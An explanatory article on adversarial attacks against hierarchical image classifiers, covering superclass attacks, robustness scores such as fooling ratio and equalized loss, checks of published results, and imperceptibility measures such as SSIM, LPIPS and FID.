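# Measuring attacks on hierarchical classifiers: superclass accuracy and imperceptibility

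## Hierarchical classifiers and the attacks made on them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph, for example, it might return "Persian cat". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from large numbers of labelled examples. A hierarchical classifier returns both a specific class, such as "Persian cat", and a broad one, such as "animal". An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input, usually very slightly, so that the classifier makes a mistake. Researchers have studied attacks on the specific class for more than a decade, but attacks on the broad class drew attention only from about 2021.

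### Fine labels and superclasses

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), a small public dataset of clothing images, illustrates the two levels. It contains 70,000 greyscale images of products from the online retailer Zalando, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes of 7,000. Fashion experts at the company assigned the classes, and a second team reviewed them. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

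The ten classes are the fine labels, the most specific answers that the classifier can return. A superclass, which some authors call a coarse label, is a group of fine labels treated as one broad class. Fashion-MNIST comes without superclasses, so anyone who wants them has to draw them up. Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael (2022), in *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks*, grouped the garments by where people wear them:

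| Superclass | Fine labels |
|---|---|
| Top | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt |
| Bottom | Trouser |
| Shoes | Sandal, sneaker, ankle boot |
| Dress | Dress |
| Other | Bag |

Three of the five superclasses (trousers, dresses and bags) contain only one fine label each, so any wrong fine label for these images is also a wrong superclass. They make up 3,000 of the 10,000 test images. A prediction can have the wrong fine label but the right superclass only for tops and shoes.

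A classifier that mistakes a shirt for a pullover makes a fine error, because it has the wrong garment but the right superclass. If it mistakes the shirt for a sneaker, it makes a superclass error. Ordinary accuracy counts the two errors equally, though in many uses their consequences are very different. *H²EDL* (2026), a paper on hierarchical classification, gives a medical example, in which confusing two subtypes of mole does little harm but calling a melanoma benign may do serious harm. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can safely mistake a Persian cat for a Siamese cat, but not for a sign that sets a minimum speed of 120 km/h.

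Superclasses are still a crude stand-in for harm. Under the clothing table, mistaking a shirt for a dress counts as much as mistaking it for an ankle boot. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) avoids a sharp boundary between superclasses by grading each mistake by the distance in meaning between the wrong label and the right one. Kumano and colleagues keep the boundary but point out that classes can be grouped by any principle, including danger, and not only by visual similarity.

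### Two designs, and where each can fail

The simpler design is the mapped classifier, which consists of a fine classifier and a fixed table that lists the superclass of each fine label. For the clothing data, the fine classifier computes ten scores, one per fine label, and returns the label with the highest score. The table then gives that label's superclass. If k(x) is the fine label returned for image x, and T is the table, the superclass is T(k(x)). Adding such a table turns any ordinary classifier into a mapped classifier without retraining.

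Altering the image changes only the scores, so an attacker can't exploit the table. For example, a picture of a shirt might score 9 for shirt, 8 for T-shirt, 7 for pullover, 6 for dress, 5 for coat and less than 2 for everything else. An attack that lowers the shirt score to 7.5 makes T-shirt the winner, which is a fine error, but the table still returns "top". To cause a superclass error, the attack has to make some label that isn't a top score higher than all four tops. Dress is the obvious candidate, and it must overtake T-shirt and pullover as well as shirt. Alkhouri and colleagues build their attack around this requirement.

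A coarse-to-fine classifier works in the opposite order. A first classifier picks one of the five superclasses, and a second classifier then chooses among that superclass's fine labels. If an attack changes the first classifier's output from "top" to "shoes", the fine label will be wrong too, because the shoe classifier has no output for shirts. An attack on the second stage can change "shirt" to "pullover" but cannot change the superclass, so an attacker who wants a superclass error must change the first classifier's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Atia and Alkhouri, 2021) computes perturbations against this design by convex optimisation, a family of minimisation problems that computers solve reliably. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) treats the coarse and fine stages as separate targets.

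Some systems fall between the two designs. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network for the superclasses and a further network for the fine labels inside each superclass. No stage makes a final choice before the next begins. The system multiplies the probabilities instead:

P(fine label) = P(fine label, given the superclass) × P(superclass)

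and it returns the fine label with the largest product. This opens a route to a superclass error that a strict coarse-to-fine classifier does not have. Say the coarse network puts 0.55 on tops and 0.45 on shoes, so that it is still right. If the network for tops is torn between garments and gives shirt only 0.4, its best label, while the network for shoes gives sneaker 0.9, the products are 0.22 for shirt and 0.405 for sneaker. The system returns "sneaker" although its coarse network favoured tops. Ma and colleagues found that attacks computed against the coarse network alone were weaker than attacks computed against the whole system, and this arithmetic suggests one reason.

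### What the attacker knows and wants

A perturbation is the change that an attack adds to an input. For an image x, the perturbation η is a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three per pixel in colour), and the attacked image is x + η. A perturbation is adversarial if someone computed it to make the classifier err. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses "adversarial perturbation" more narrowly, to mean only the smallest change that alters the label.

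Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access knows none of the model's internal details. The gradients matter most because the attacker can use them to work out which way to change each pixel. During training, a network minimises a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.

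Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with one label the attacker chose in advance. A superclass attack succeeds with any label from a set, unlike either of these. For a shirt, the set has six labels: trouser, dress, sandal, sneaker, bag and ankle boot.

Both targeted and untargeted attacks can be adapted to change the predicted superclass. Ma and colleagues run a targeted attack on each label outside the true superclass in turn and stop at the first success. This is thorough, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 fine labels in groups of five, a single image can take as many as 95 runs. Kumano and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, a single untargeted run whose loss lowers the score of the true superclass as a whole instead of the true label alone.

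### How large is a perturbation?

To say that a change is small, one needs a single number for its size. Attack papers mostly use one of three norms:

- the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels;
- the l2 norm squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

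An example image has four pixels with brightness values x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Perturbation A changes two pixels strongly, and perturbation B changes all four moderately.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Attacked image | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.45, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95) |
| l1 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
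| l2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 |
| l∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A is the smaller change in the l1 norm, B is smaller in the l∞ norm, and they are equal in the l2 norm, so the size of a change means little unless the norm is stated. For example, a limit of 0.3 in the l∞ norm permits B but forbids A, while a limit of 0.8 in the l1 norm permits A but forbids B.

A perturbation's size in one norm also doesn't determine its size in another. A common limit is 8/255 in the l∞ norm. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every pixel move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. On a Fashion-MNIST image, an attack that moves all 784 pixels by that amount has an l2 norm of 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88. Changing one pixel from black to white has a similar l2 norm of 1, but its l∞ norm is about 32 times the limit.

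All three norms are calculated from pixel values without accounting for how people see. Some researchers therefore also report SSIM, which compares the structure of images, or LPIPS, which compares their internal features in a neural network.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. The usual example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured to be about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD begins at a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

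MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). It chooses each step using accumulated past gradients as well as the latest one, which steadies its direction and helps it escape poor local maxima of the loss. It also divides the budget ε into T equal steps, so with ε = 0.3 and T = 10, each pixel moves by at most 0.03 per step and the total cannot exceed 0.3. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs a correction after each step because its random start and unrestricted step size can take it over the budget.

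A minimum-distortion attack seeks the smallest perturbation that causes the error, without a set budget. DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the classifier near the current image to calculate the nearest boundary between labels. It moves the image to that boundary and repeats the process from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced DeepFool, acknowledge that the search is greedy and may miss the true minimum, so the sizes it finds are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation.

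For each image, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails, while a minimum-distortion attack gives the size of the perturbation it needed. Neither PGD nor DeepFool targets superclasses in its original form. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it may well stop when a shirt is classified as a "pullover", even if both belong to the same superclass.

The main defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker attacks made without access to the network. Any robustness figure therefore depends on what the attacker knew as well as on the budget.

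### The superclass adversarial example

Kumano and colleagues give the formal definition. Let f(x) be the fine label that the classifier predicts for image x, let y be the true fine label, and let S(y) be the set of all fine labels in the same superclass as y. Let d be a distance between images, such as the l∞ norm of their difference. An image x′ is a superclass adversarial example of x if

f(x′) ∉ S(y) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

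The definition requires that the predicted label lie outside the true superclass and that the image change by no more than the budget. For a shirt, S(y) contains "T-shirt", "pullover", "coat" and "shirt", so a prediction of "bag" meets the first condition but "coat" does not. For a trouser, S(y) contains only "trouser", so the definition is the same as that of an ordinary adversarial example.

Ma and colleagues also require that the classifier label the original image correctly and that the attacked image be perceptually indistinguishable from it. The first requirement affects the count because the wording of Kumano and colleagues allows x′ to equal x, so an image that the classifier already puts in the wrong superclass qualifies with no change. A comparison of superclass accuracy (the share of inputs whose predicted superclass is right) before and after an attack has to separate these images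 from those that the attack moved to a wrong superclass.

The perceptual requirement is harder to apply. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that perceptual distance is difficult to measure and that researchers, themselves included, often limit a norm instead. In practice, ε is then the only safeguard against a noticeable change, and the definition sets no upper limit on ε. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an l∞ limit of 1 would let the attacker replace the shirt with a photograph of a sneaker.

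## How success on the superclass is scored

An attack on the superclass either succeeds or fails on each image, and a score condenses the results for many images into one number. The basic score is superclass accuracy, which Kumano and colleagues define as the share of images whose predicted superclass matches the true one. With k(x), T and y as before, the formula for n images is

superclass accuracy = (number of images with T(k(x)) = T(y)) / n.

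CA is the superclass accuracy before the attack, and CA_pert is the same accuracy under attack. A classifier that puts 970 of 1,000 images in the right superclass before an attack and 400 after it has a CA of 97% and a CA_pert of 40%.

### Fooling ratio and equalized loss

A fall of 57 percentage points is a smaller loss for a classifier that began at 97% than for one that began at 60%. Alkhouri and colleagues therefore divide by the clean accuracy, and they do it in two ways. The superclass fooling ratio is

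ζ = (CA − CA_pert) / CA = (0.97 − 0.40) / 0.97 = 58.8%,

and the equalized loss is

ξ = (1 − CA_pert) / CA = (1 − 0.40) / 0.97 = 61.9%.

The numerator of ζ is the accuracy that the classifier lost. The numerator of ξ is its whole error rate under attack, including errors that it made before anyone touched the images. Subtracting one from the other gives

ξ − ζ = [(1 − CA_pert) − (CA − CA_pert)] / CA = (1 − CA) / CA.

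CA_pert cancels, so the gap depends on the classifier, not the attack. In the example, the gap is 0.03/0.97, or 3.1 points. The two scores therefore rank attacks in the same order for a given classifier and set of images, so reporting both adds no information about which attack is stronger.

ξ exceeds 100% when CA_pert drops below 1 − CA, so it is not a percentage of any total. In the example, this happens when fewer than 30 images remain in the right superclass. An attack that leaves none there gives a ξ of 1/0.97, or 103.1%.

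The equalized loss comes from research on a different problem, classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. In *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) objected that an older score, the relative loss of accuracy, favours poor classifiers. That score has the same formula as ζ. A classifier that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time with or without the wrong labels, so its relative loss is 0. A classifier that falls from 100% to 96% has a relative loss of 0.04 and looks less robust than the guesser. The equalized loss is 1 for the guesser and 0.04 for the good classifier.

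The same thing happened with real data. Sáez and colleagues trained a decision tree and a support vector machine on 32 datasets, then again with 10% of the training labels changed at random. On a dataset called vowel, the support vector machine fell from 99.33% to 87.11% accuracy and the tree from 78.59% to 74.91%. The tree had the lower relative loss (0.047 against 0.123), although the support vector machine was more accurate both times. The equalized loss was lower for the support vector machine (0.130 against 0.319). Sáez and colleagues accept that the relative loss may be enough for someone studying a single classifier.

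Attacks do far more damage than 10% label noise, and here the correction can backfire. As CA_pert approaches zero, ξ approaches 1/CA, which reflects only how good the classifier was on clean images. Kumano and colleagues ran an ordinary untargeted attack on two classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their superclass accuracies give these scores:

| Training of the ImageNet classifier | CA | CA_pert | ζ | ξ |
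|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 12.2% | 85.1% | 107.5% |
| Adversarial | 64.2% | 26.1% | 59.3% | 115.1% |

The adversarially trained classifier did worse on ξ, even though it kept more than twice as many images in the right superclass. CA and CA_pert together are more useful for comparing classifiers than either ratio. The same applies to comparing groupings of the labels, because the same fine classifier has a different CA under each grouping.

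### Checking published scores

The gap between ξ and ζ depends only on CA, so a reader can test a published pair of scores without the data. Rearranging the identity gives CA = 1/(1 + gap). The table applies this formula to the results of Alkhouri and colleagues, who attacked a clothing classifier and a classifier that sorts artificial signals into 15 classes.

| Classifier | Attack | ζ | ξ | Gap (points) | Implied CA |
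|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Superclass attack | 95.81% | 98.6% | 2.79 | 97.3% |
| Clothing | MI-FGSM | 41.95% | 44.75% | 2.80 | 97.3% |
| Clothing | PGD | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Signals | Superclass attack | 99.07% | 100% | 0.93 | 99.1% |
| Signals | Fine attack | 54.79% | 71.61% | 16.82 | 85.6% |

The clothing classifier had a superclass accuracy of 97.27% on the test images, so ξ should exceed ζ by 2.73/97.27, or 2.81 points. The first two rows match this to within rounding. The PGD row gives 40.1% for both scores, which could be equal only if the classifier made no superclass errors on clean images. If ζ is correct, ξ should be 42.9%, and if ξ is correct, ζ should be 37.3%. Someone may have entered one number twice, or the PGD scores may cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack. In either case, PGD is much less successful than the superclass attack,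 so the discrepancy doesn't change the comparison.

The two signal rows imply different clean accuracies for one classifier, so at least one row must be wrong. The same article reports that 8 of 1,000 signals were still in the right superclass after the superclass attack, so CA_pert was 0.8%. With a CA of 85.6%, ζ is 0.848/0.856 = 99.07%, as printed, but ξ is 0.992/0.856 = 115.9%, not the printed 100%. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the score for an ordinary percentage and capped it at 100%.

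One mismatch has no such explanation. For MI-FGSM, a ζ of 41.95% means that 56.5% of the clothing images kept their superclass over 1,000 trials, but Alkhouri and colleagues also report that nearly 50% kept it across all 10,000 test images. A random sample of 1,000 would rarely differ that much from the full set.

### What counts as fooling the classifier

"Fooling ratio" has more than one meaning. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v to add to any image. Their fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes, that is, those with k(x + v) ≠ k(x). This ratio doesn't depend on the true label, so an image counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

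Alkhouri and colleagues credit the fooling ratio to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues but describe it as the percentage of correctly classified data that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify. Their formula gives a third quantity, the relative loss of accuracy that Sáez and colleagues criticised. All three quantities are equal if the classifier makes no errors on clean images. Otherwise they can differ because of the images it misclassified before the attack.

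The example has 30 of these. Suppose the attack moves 580 of the other 970 images to a wrong superclass and leaves 390 where they were. Suppose it also moves 10 of the 30 into the right superclass by accident, and 5 more from one wrong superclass to another. The total in the right superclass is still 390 + 10 = 400, but the attack now has six possible scores:

| What the score measures | Calculation | Score |
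|---|---|---|
| Fall in superclass accuracy | (970 − 400)/1,000 | 57.0% |
| ζ, by its formula | (970 − 400)/970 | 58.8% |
| Predicted superclass changed | (580 + 10 + 5)/1,000 | 59.5% |
| Right before, wrong after | 580/970 | 59.8% |
| Wrong after the attack | 600/1,000 | 60.0% |
| ξ | 600/970 | 61.9% |

The measures differ only modestly because the classifier was already accurate before the attack. But for the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, accuracy falls by 38.1 points, ζ is 59.3%, the error rate under attack is 73.9% and ξ is 115.1%.

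The attack that Alkhouri and colleagues test may accidentally correct some of the classifier's mistakes. It searches for a perturbation η with T(k(x + η)) ≠ T(k(x)), so it only has to move the image out of the superclass that the classifier first predicted. If the classifier mistakes a dress for a shirt, a perturbation that changes the prediction to "dress" meets this condition but counts as a failure when measured against the true label. At 97.27% accuracy, 273 of the 10,000 clothing images start in the wrong superclass. Alkhouri and colleagues count the attack as a failure on the 194 images that are in the right superclass afterwards. Some of those 194 may be images that the classifier first got wrong and the attack corrected.

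Researchers also differ over which images to include. Ma and colleagues require that the model classify the clean image correctly for an attacked image to count as a hierarchical adversarial example, but they report accuracy over the whole test set for untargeted attacks and over 1,000 randomly chosen test images for their targeted attack. Those accuracies therefore include images that the model misclassified before the attack, which can't count as adversarial examples under the definition.

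The score also depends on when the label is read. Kumano and colleagues stop an attack as soon as the predicted superclass is wrong. An ordinary attack that passes through a wrong superclass therefore counts as a success, even if its final label would have been in the correct superclass. Ma and colleagues read the label after the last step of each targeted run and count a success only if it matches the target. If they aim to turn a fish into a bus and get a train, the run fails, even though the superclass is wrong. They later try "train" as a target too, so this rule probably lowers the attack's measured success only slightly.

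A fine attack raises one more question, which is whether it has to leave the superclass intact. Suppose the example classifier gives the right fine label to 900 images before the attack and 100 after it. The attacked images then fall into three groups:

- 100 with the right fine label;
- 300 with a wrong fine label in the right superclass;
- 600 with a wrong superclass.

The fine attack succeeds on 900 images, or 90%, by the usual rule. If it must preserve the superclass, it succeeds on only 300, or 30%. The stricter rule makes sense for an attacker who wants the predicted superclass to look normal, and it stops the 600 superclass errors from counting as successes at both levels. Jeanneret and colleagues built attacks for both purposes. One targets only classes within a chosen distance of the true class in a tree of labels, and another targets only those at or beyond that distance.

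### The retained share and its chance baseline

The retained share is the proportion of fine errors that stay inside the right superclass. In a mapped classifier every correct fine label also gives the correct superclass, so the two accuracies are enough to calculate it:

retained share = (superclass accuracy − fine accuracy) / (1 − fine accuracy).

For the attacked example this is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 33.3%. That score should be compared with the rate random errors would produce. In CIFAR-100, 4 of the 99 possible wrong fine labels for an image share its correct superclass, so a random wrong label stays in the superclass 4.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead use 5%, the chance of picking the right superclass out of 20. That baseline counts the correct fine label as a possible outcome, even though the score covers only images whose fine label is wrong.

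The error is small for CIFAR-100 but larger for CIFAR-10, which Ma and colleagues divide into six animals and four vehicles. They take chance to be 50%, but a random wrong label stays within the superclass 5 times in 9 for an animal and 3 times in 9 for a vehicle. With equal numbers of images per class, the average is 46.7%. For the clothing table, the chance is 3 in 9 for tops, 2 in 9 for shoes and zero for superclasses with a single fine label, for an average of 20%. The clothing classifier of Alkhouri and colleagues had 90.09% fine accuracy and 97.27% superclass accuracy on clean images, so 72.5% of its fine errors stayed within the superclass.

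Comparing results with chance can reverse their ranking. For networks with ordinary training under an untargeted PGD attack, Ma and colleagues report a retained share of 80.00% on CIFAR-10 and 36.80% on CIFAR-100. The first is 1.7 times chance and the second about 9 times, so the errors on CIFAR-100 cluster much more strongly around the right superclass. The 36.80% is uncertain, because the accuracies they give for what appears to be the same test (0.01% fine and 24.89% superclass) imply a retained share of 24.88%, which is still six times chance.

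Group size has a similar effect within one dataset. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet (2021)* counts how many adversarial examples stay within their original group of classes. Three of its groups for AlexNet, an early image network, show why the raw share misleads:

| Group | Classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Chance | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 522 | 90.0% | 52.2% | 1.7 |
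| Equipment | 37 | 20.0% | 3.6% | 5.5 |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 43.9% | 2.5% | 17.5 |

Chance is the number of other classes in the group divided by 999. Artifacts have by far the highest raw share, mostly because more than half of all ImageNet classes are artifacts. Errors on musical instruments are the most concentrated relative to chance.

Even with the right baseline, the retained share does not measure how much damage an attack did. Ma and colleagues noticed that it was about the same for clean and attacked images, and they concluded that an untargeted attack is no better than an unaltered image at degrading robustness on the superclass. Their own accuracies contradict this. The rate of superclass errors is a product of two factors:

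1 − superclass accuracy = (1 − fine accuracy) × (1 − retained share).

An attack can multiply the first factor while leaving the second almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, attacking the network with ordinary training lowered its retained share only from 84.46% to 80.00%. But its fine accuracy fell from 92.88% to zero, and its superclass errors rose from 1.07% of images to 20.27%, about nineteen times as many. Four images in five still kept their superclass, so the attack was a poor way to cause superclass errors.

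### The superclass confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts every combination of true and predicted class. For superclasses it has one row per true superclass and one column per predicted superclass. Images on the diagonal are in the right superclass, and dividing their number by the total gives superclass accuracy. The following invented matrix spreads the example's 1,000 attacked images over the clothing superclasses, with 100 images per fine label:

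| True superclass | Top | Bottom | Shoes | Dress | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **100** | 10 | 0 | 170 | 120 | 400 |
| Bottom | 20 | **10** | 0 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Shoes | 5 | 0 | **270** | 0 | 25 | 300 |
| Dress | 75 | 15 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 100 |
| Other | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | **10** | 100 |

The diagonal adds up to 400, so CA_pert is 40%, as before. But the attack had little effect on shoes, 90% of which are still classified as shoes, compared with only 25% of tops and 10% of each remaining superclass that are still classified correctly. Outside shoes, accuracy is 130/700, or 18.6%. Averaging the five superclasses equally gives 29% instead of 40%, because shoes and tops no longer count for more than the others. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training (2021)* calls a class robust if its robustness is above the overall figure and vulnerable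 if it is below. In the example, shoes are robust and the other four superclasses are vulnerable.

The columns show where the errors went. Here 240 of the 600 superclass errors landed on "dress" and only 25 on "bottom". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations also concentrated errors strongly. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, they linked each class to the label that most of its attacked images received, and the links led to a few dominant labels. A dominant label would appear as a heavy column in a confusion matrix. It also affects the superclass score, because an image pushed to a dominant label keeps its superclass only if that label is in the same superclass.

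A pair of matrices, one for clean images and one for attacked images, cannot show what happened to each image. The 400 images on the diagonal could all have been classified correctly from the start, or 10 of them could have been wrong until the attack accidentally corrected them, and the matrix would be the same. Telling these cases apart requires a record of both predictions for every image. The matrix also doesn't show errors within a superclass, so a shirt classified as a coat is counted on the diagonal along with the shirts that the classifier still recognises.

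*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models (2021)* uses an attack confusion matrix, in which each entry M(i, j) is the success rate of a targeted attack that tries to get images of class i classified as class j. An ordinary confusion matrix counts each image once, but here each entry comes from a separate attack, so a row can add up to more than 100%. The matrix shows which errors an attacker could cause, including those that an untargeted attack seldom produces. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, the high rates formed blocks that followed the superclasses, especially for adversarially robust networks. For example, it was easier to get an animal classified as another animal than as a vehicle.

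## How imperceptibility is measured and tested against human judgement

A superclass score records how often an attack succeeded. To find out how visible the attack was takes a separate measurement, and attack papers mostly use one or more of these five:

| Measure | Based on | Value for no change | A more visible change should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative perturbation, ρ_p | Norm of the perturbation and norm of the image | 0 | a higher value |
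| l∞ budget, ε | Largest permitted change to any pixel | 0 | a higher value |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure of two images | 1 | a lower value |
| LPIPS | Network features of two images | 0 | a higher value |
| FID | Network features of two sets of images | 0 | a higher value |

### Relative perturbation and the l∞ budget

Relative perturbation divides the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the image:

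ρ_p = ‖η‖_p / ‖x‖_p

The subscript p names the norm, so ρ_2 uses the l2 norm and ρ_∞ the l∞ norm. The value has no upper limit. Alkhouri and colleagues average it over the n test images and call the result σ_p:

σ_p = (1/n) × Σ ρ_p(x)

Dividing by ‖x‖ makes the score depend on how bright the image is. If an attack brightens every pixel by 0.02, ρ_2 is 2.5% for an image whose pixels all started at 0.8 and 10% for one whose pixels all started at 0.2. Fashion-MNIST garments sit on a black background, so a thin sandal has a smaller norm than a coat, and the same perturbation gets a higher ρ_2 on the sandal. The average also hides variation between images. A σ_2 of 15% could mean that every image changed by 15%, or that half changed by 2% and half by 28%.

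The l∞ budget caps the change to each pixel but doesn't measure the change an attack makes. Within the same budget, an attack may change every pixel or only one. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang point out in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers typically choose a norm without systematically studying how it affects the perturbation's appearance.

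No norm depends on the positions of the changed pixels. Shuffling the numbers in η leaves every norm unchanged, even if it turns a visible blotch into faint grain.

### SSIM

SSIM does take account of how pixels vary together. For two images x and y, let μ be the mean brightness of each and σ its standard deviation (unrelated to the average σ_p above). The covariance σ_xy is high when the same places are bright in both. SSIM multiplies three terms:

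- brightness = (2μ_xμ_y + C1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)
- contrast = (2σ_xσ_y + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)
- structure = (σ_xy + C3) / (σ_xσ_y + C3)

The small constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. With the usual choice of C3 = C2/2, the last two terms combine:

SSIM = brightness × (2σ_xy + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

SSIM runs from −1 to 1. Negative values occur when one image resembles the photographic negative of the other. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

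Calculating SSIM once for the whole image may work poorly, so its creators suggested applying the formula to small regions and averaging the results. *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) explains both versions. The choice between them can affect which of two perturbations gets the better score.

For example, a 4 by 4 pixel image might have brightness 0.4 in its left half and 0.6 in its right half. Three perturbations of this image have the same l2 norm. "Brightening" adds 0.1 to every pixel. "Checkerboard" alternates between adding 0.1 to one pixel and subtracting 0.1 from the next. "Spot" adds 0.4 to a single dark pixel. The constants are C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009, common values for brightness between 0 and 1.

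| | Brightening | Checkerboard | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| l1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| l2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| l∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ρ_2 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| SSIM, whole image | 0.984 | 0.676 | 0.628 |
| SSIM, average of four 2 × 2 regions | 0.982 | 0.083 | 0.757 |

For the whole image, brightening changes only the brightness term, which falls to 0.6001/0.6101, or 0.984. The spot raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.0144 and lowers the covariance from 0.01 to 0.0075, so its combined contrast and structure term is 0.0159/0.0253, or 0.629. Its brightness term of 0.999 barely changes the final score.

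The l1 and l∞ norms again rank the changes in opposite orders, and ρ_2 does not distinguish the three. SSIM clearly separates brightening from the other two. The spot scores slightly below the checkerboard when SSIM is calculated on the whole image, but far above it when SSIM is averaged over regions, because the checkerboard lowers the score of all four regions while the spot lowers only one and leaves the other three perfect. The regions here are completely flat before the attack, which exaggerates the effect, but averaging can hide a local blemish in real images too.

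SSIM can also be high for images of different things. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face. Conversely, a photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 after a slight geometric shift that left it looking much the same.

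### LPIPS

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what a neural network computes from two images. The network is one that someone has already trained, usually to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations (the intermediate numbers) at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position.
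2. At each position, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's values from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the results, add them over the channels and average over the positions.
5. Add up the averages from all the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the scaled activations, w for the weights and H × W for the number of positions in a layer,

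LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_layers (1/HW) × Σ_positions ‖w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ′)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

For example, suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, with weights 1 and 0.5. At one position, the original image gives (3, 4) and the attacked image gives (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, which the weights change to −0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.05. If the other position is unchanged, the layer contributes 0.025. If the attack had instead doubled both original activations to (6, 8), the layer would have contributed nothing, because scaling removes the difference.

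The LPIPS weights come from human judgements. People saw an image with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original, and training adjusted the weights to match their choices. On separate test images, LPIPS matched people's choices more often than SSIM or l2 distance did. No metric can match every choice, because people disagree with each other. If 80% choose one version and 20% the other, two randomly chosen people agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

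That comparison used ordinary distortions and the output of image-processing algorithms, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS works on attacks. LPIPS scores also depend on the network used to compute them, so a score of 0.1 with AlexNet isn't equivalent to 0.1 with VGG-16.

### FID

The Fréchet inception distance, FID, was made for judging image generators. It runs two sets of images through a network, typically Inception-v3, and compares the mean and covariance of the features in each set:

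FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here r is the reference set, g is the attacked set, Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

If the reference images have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the attacked images have 2.3 and 1.2, the FID is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

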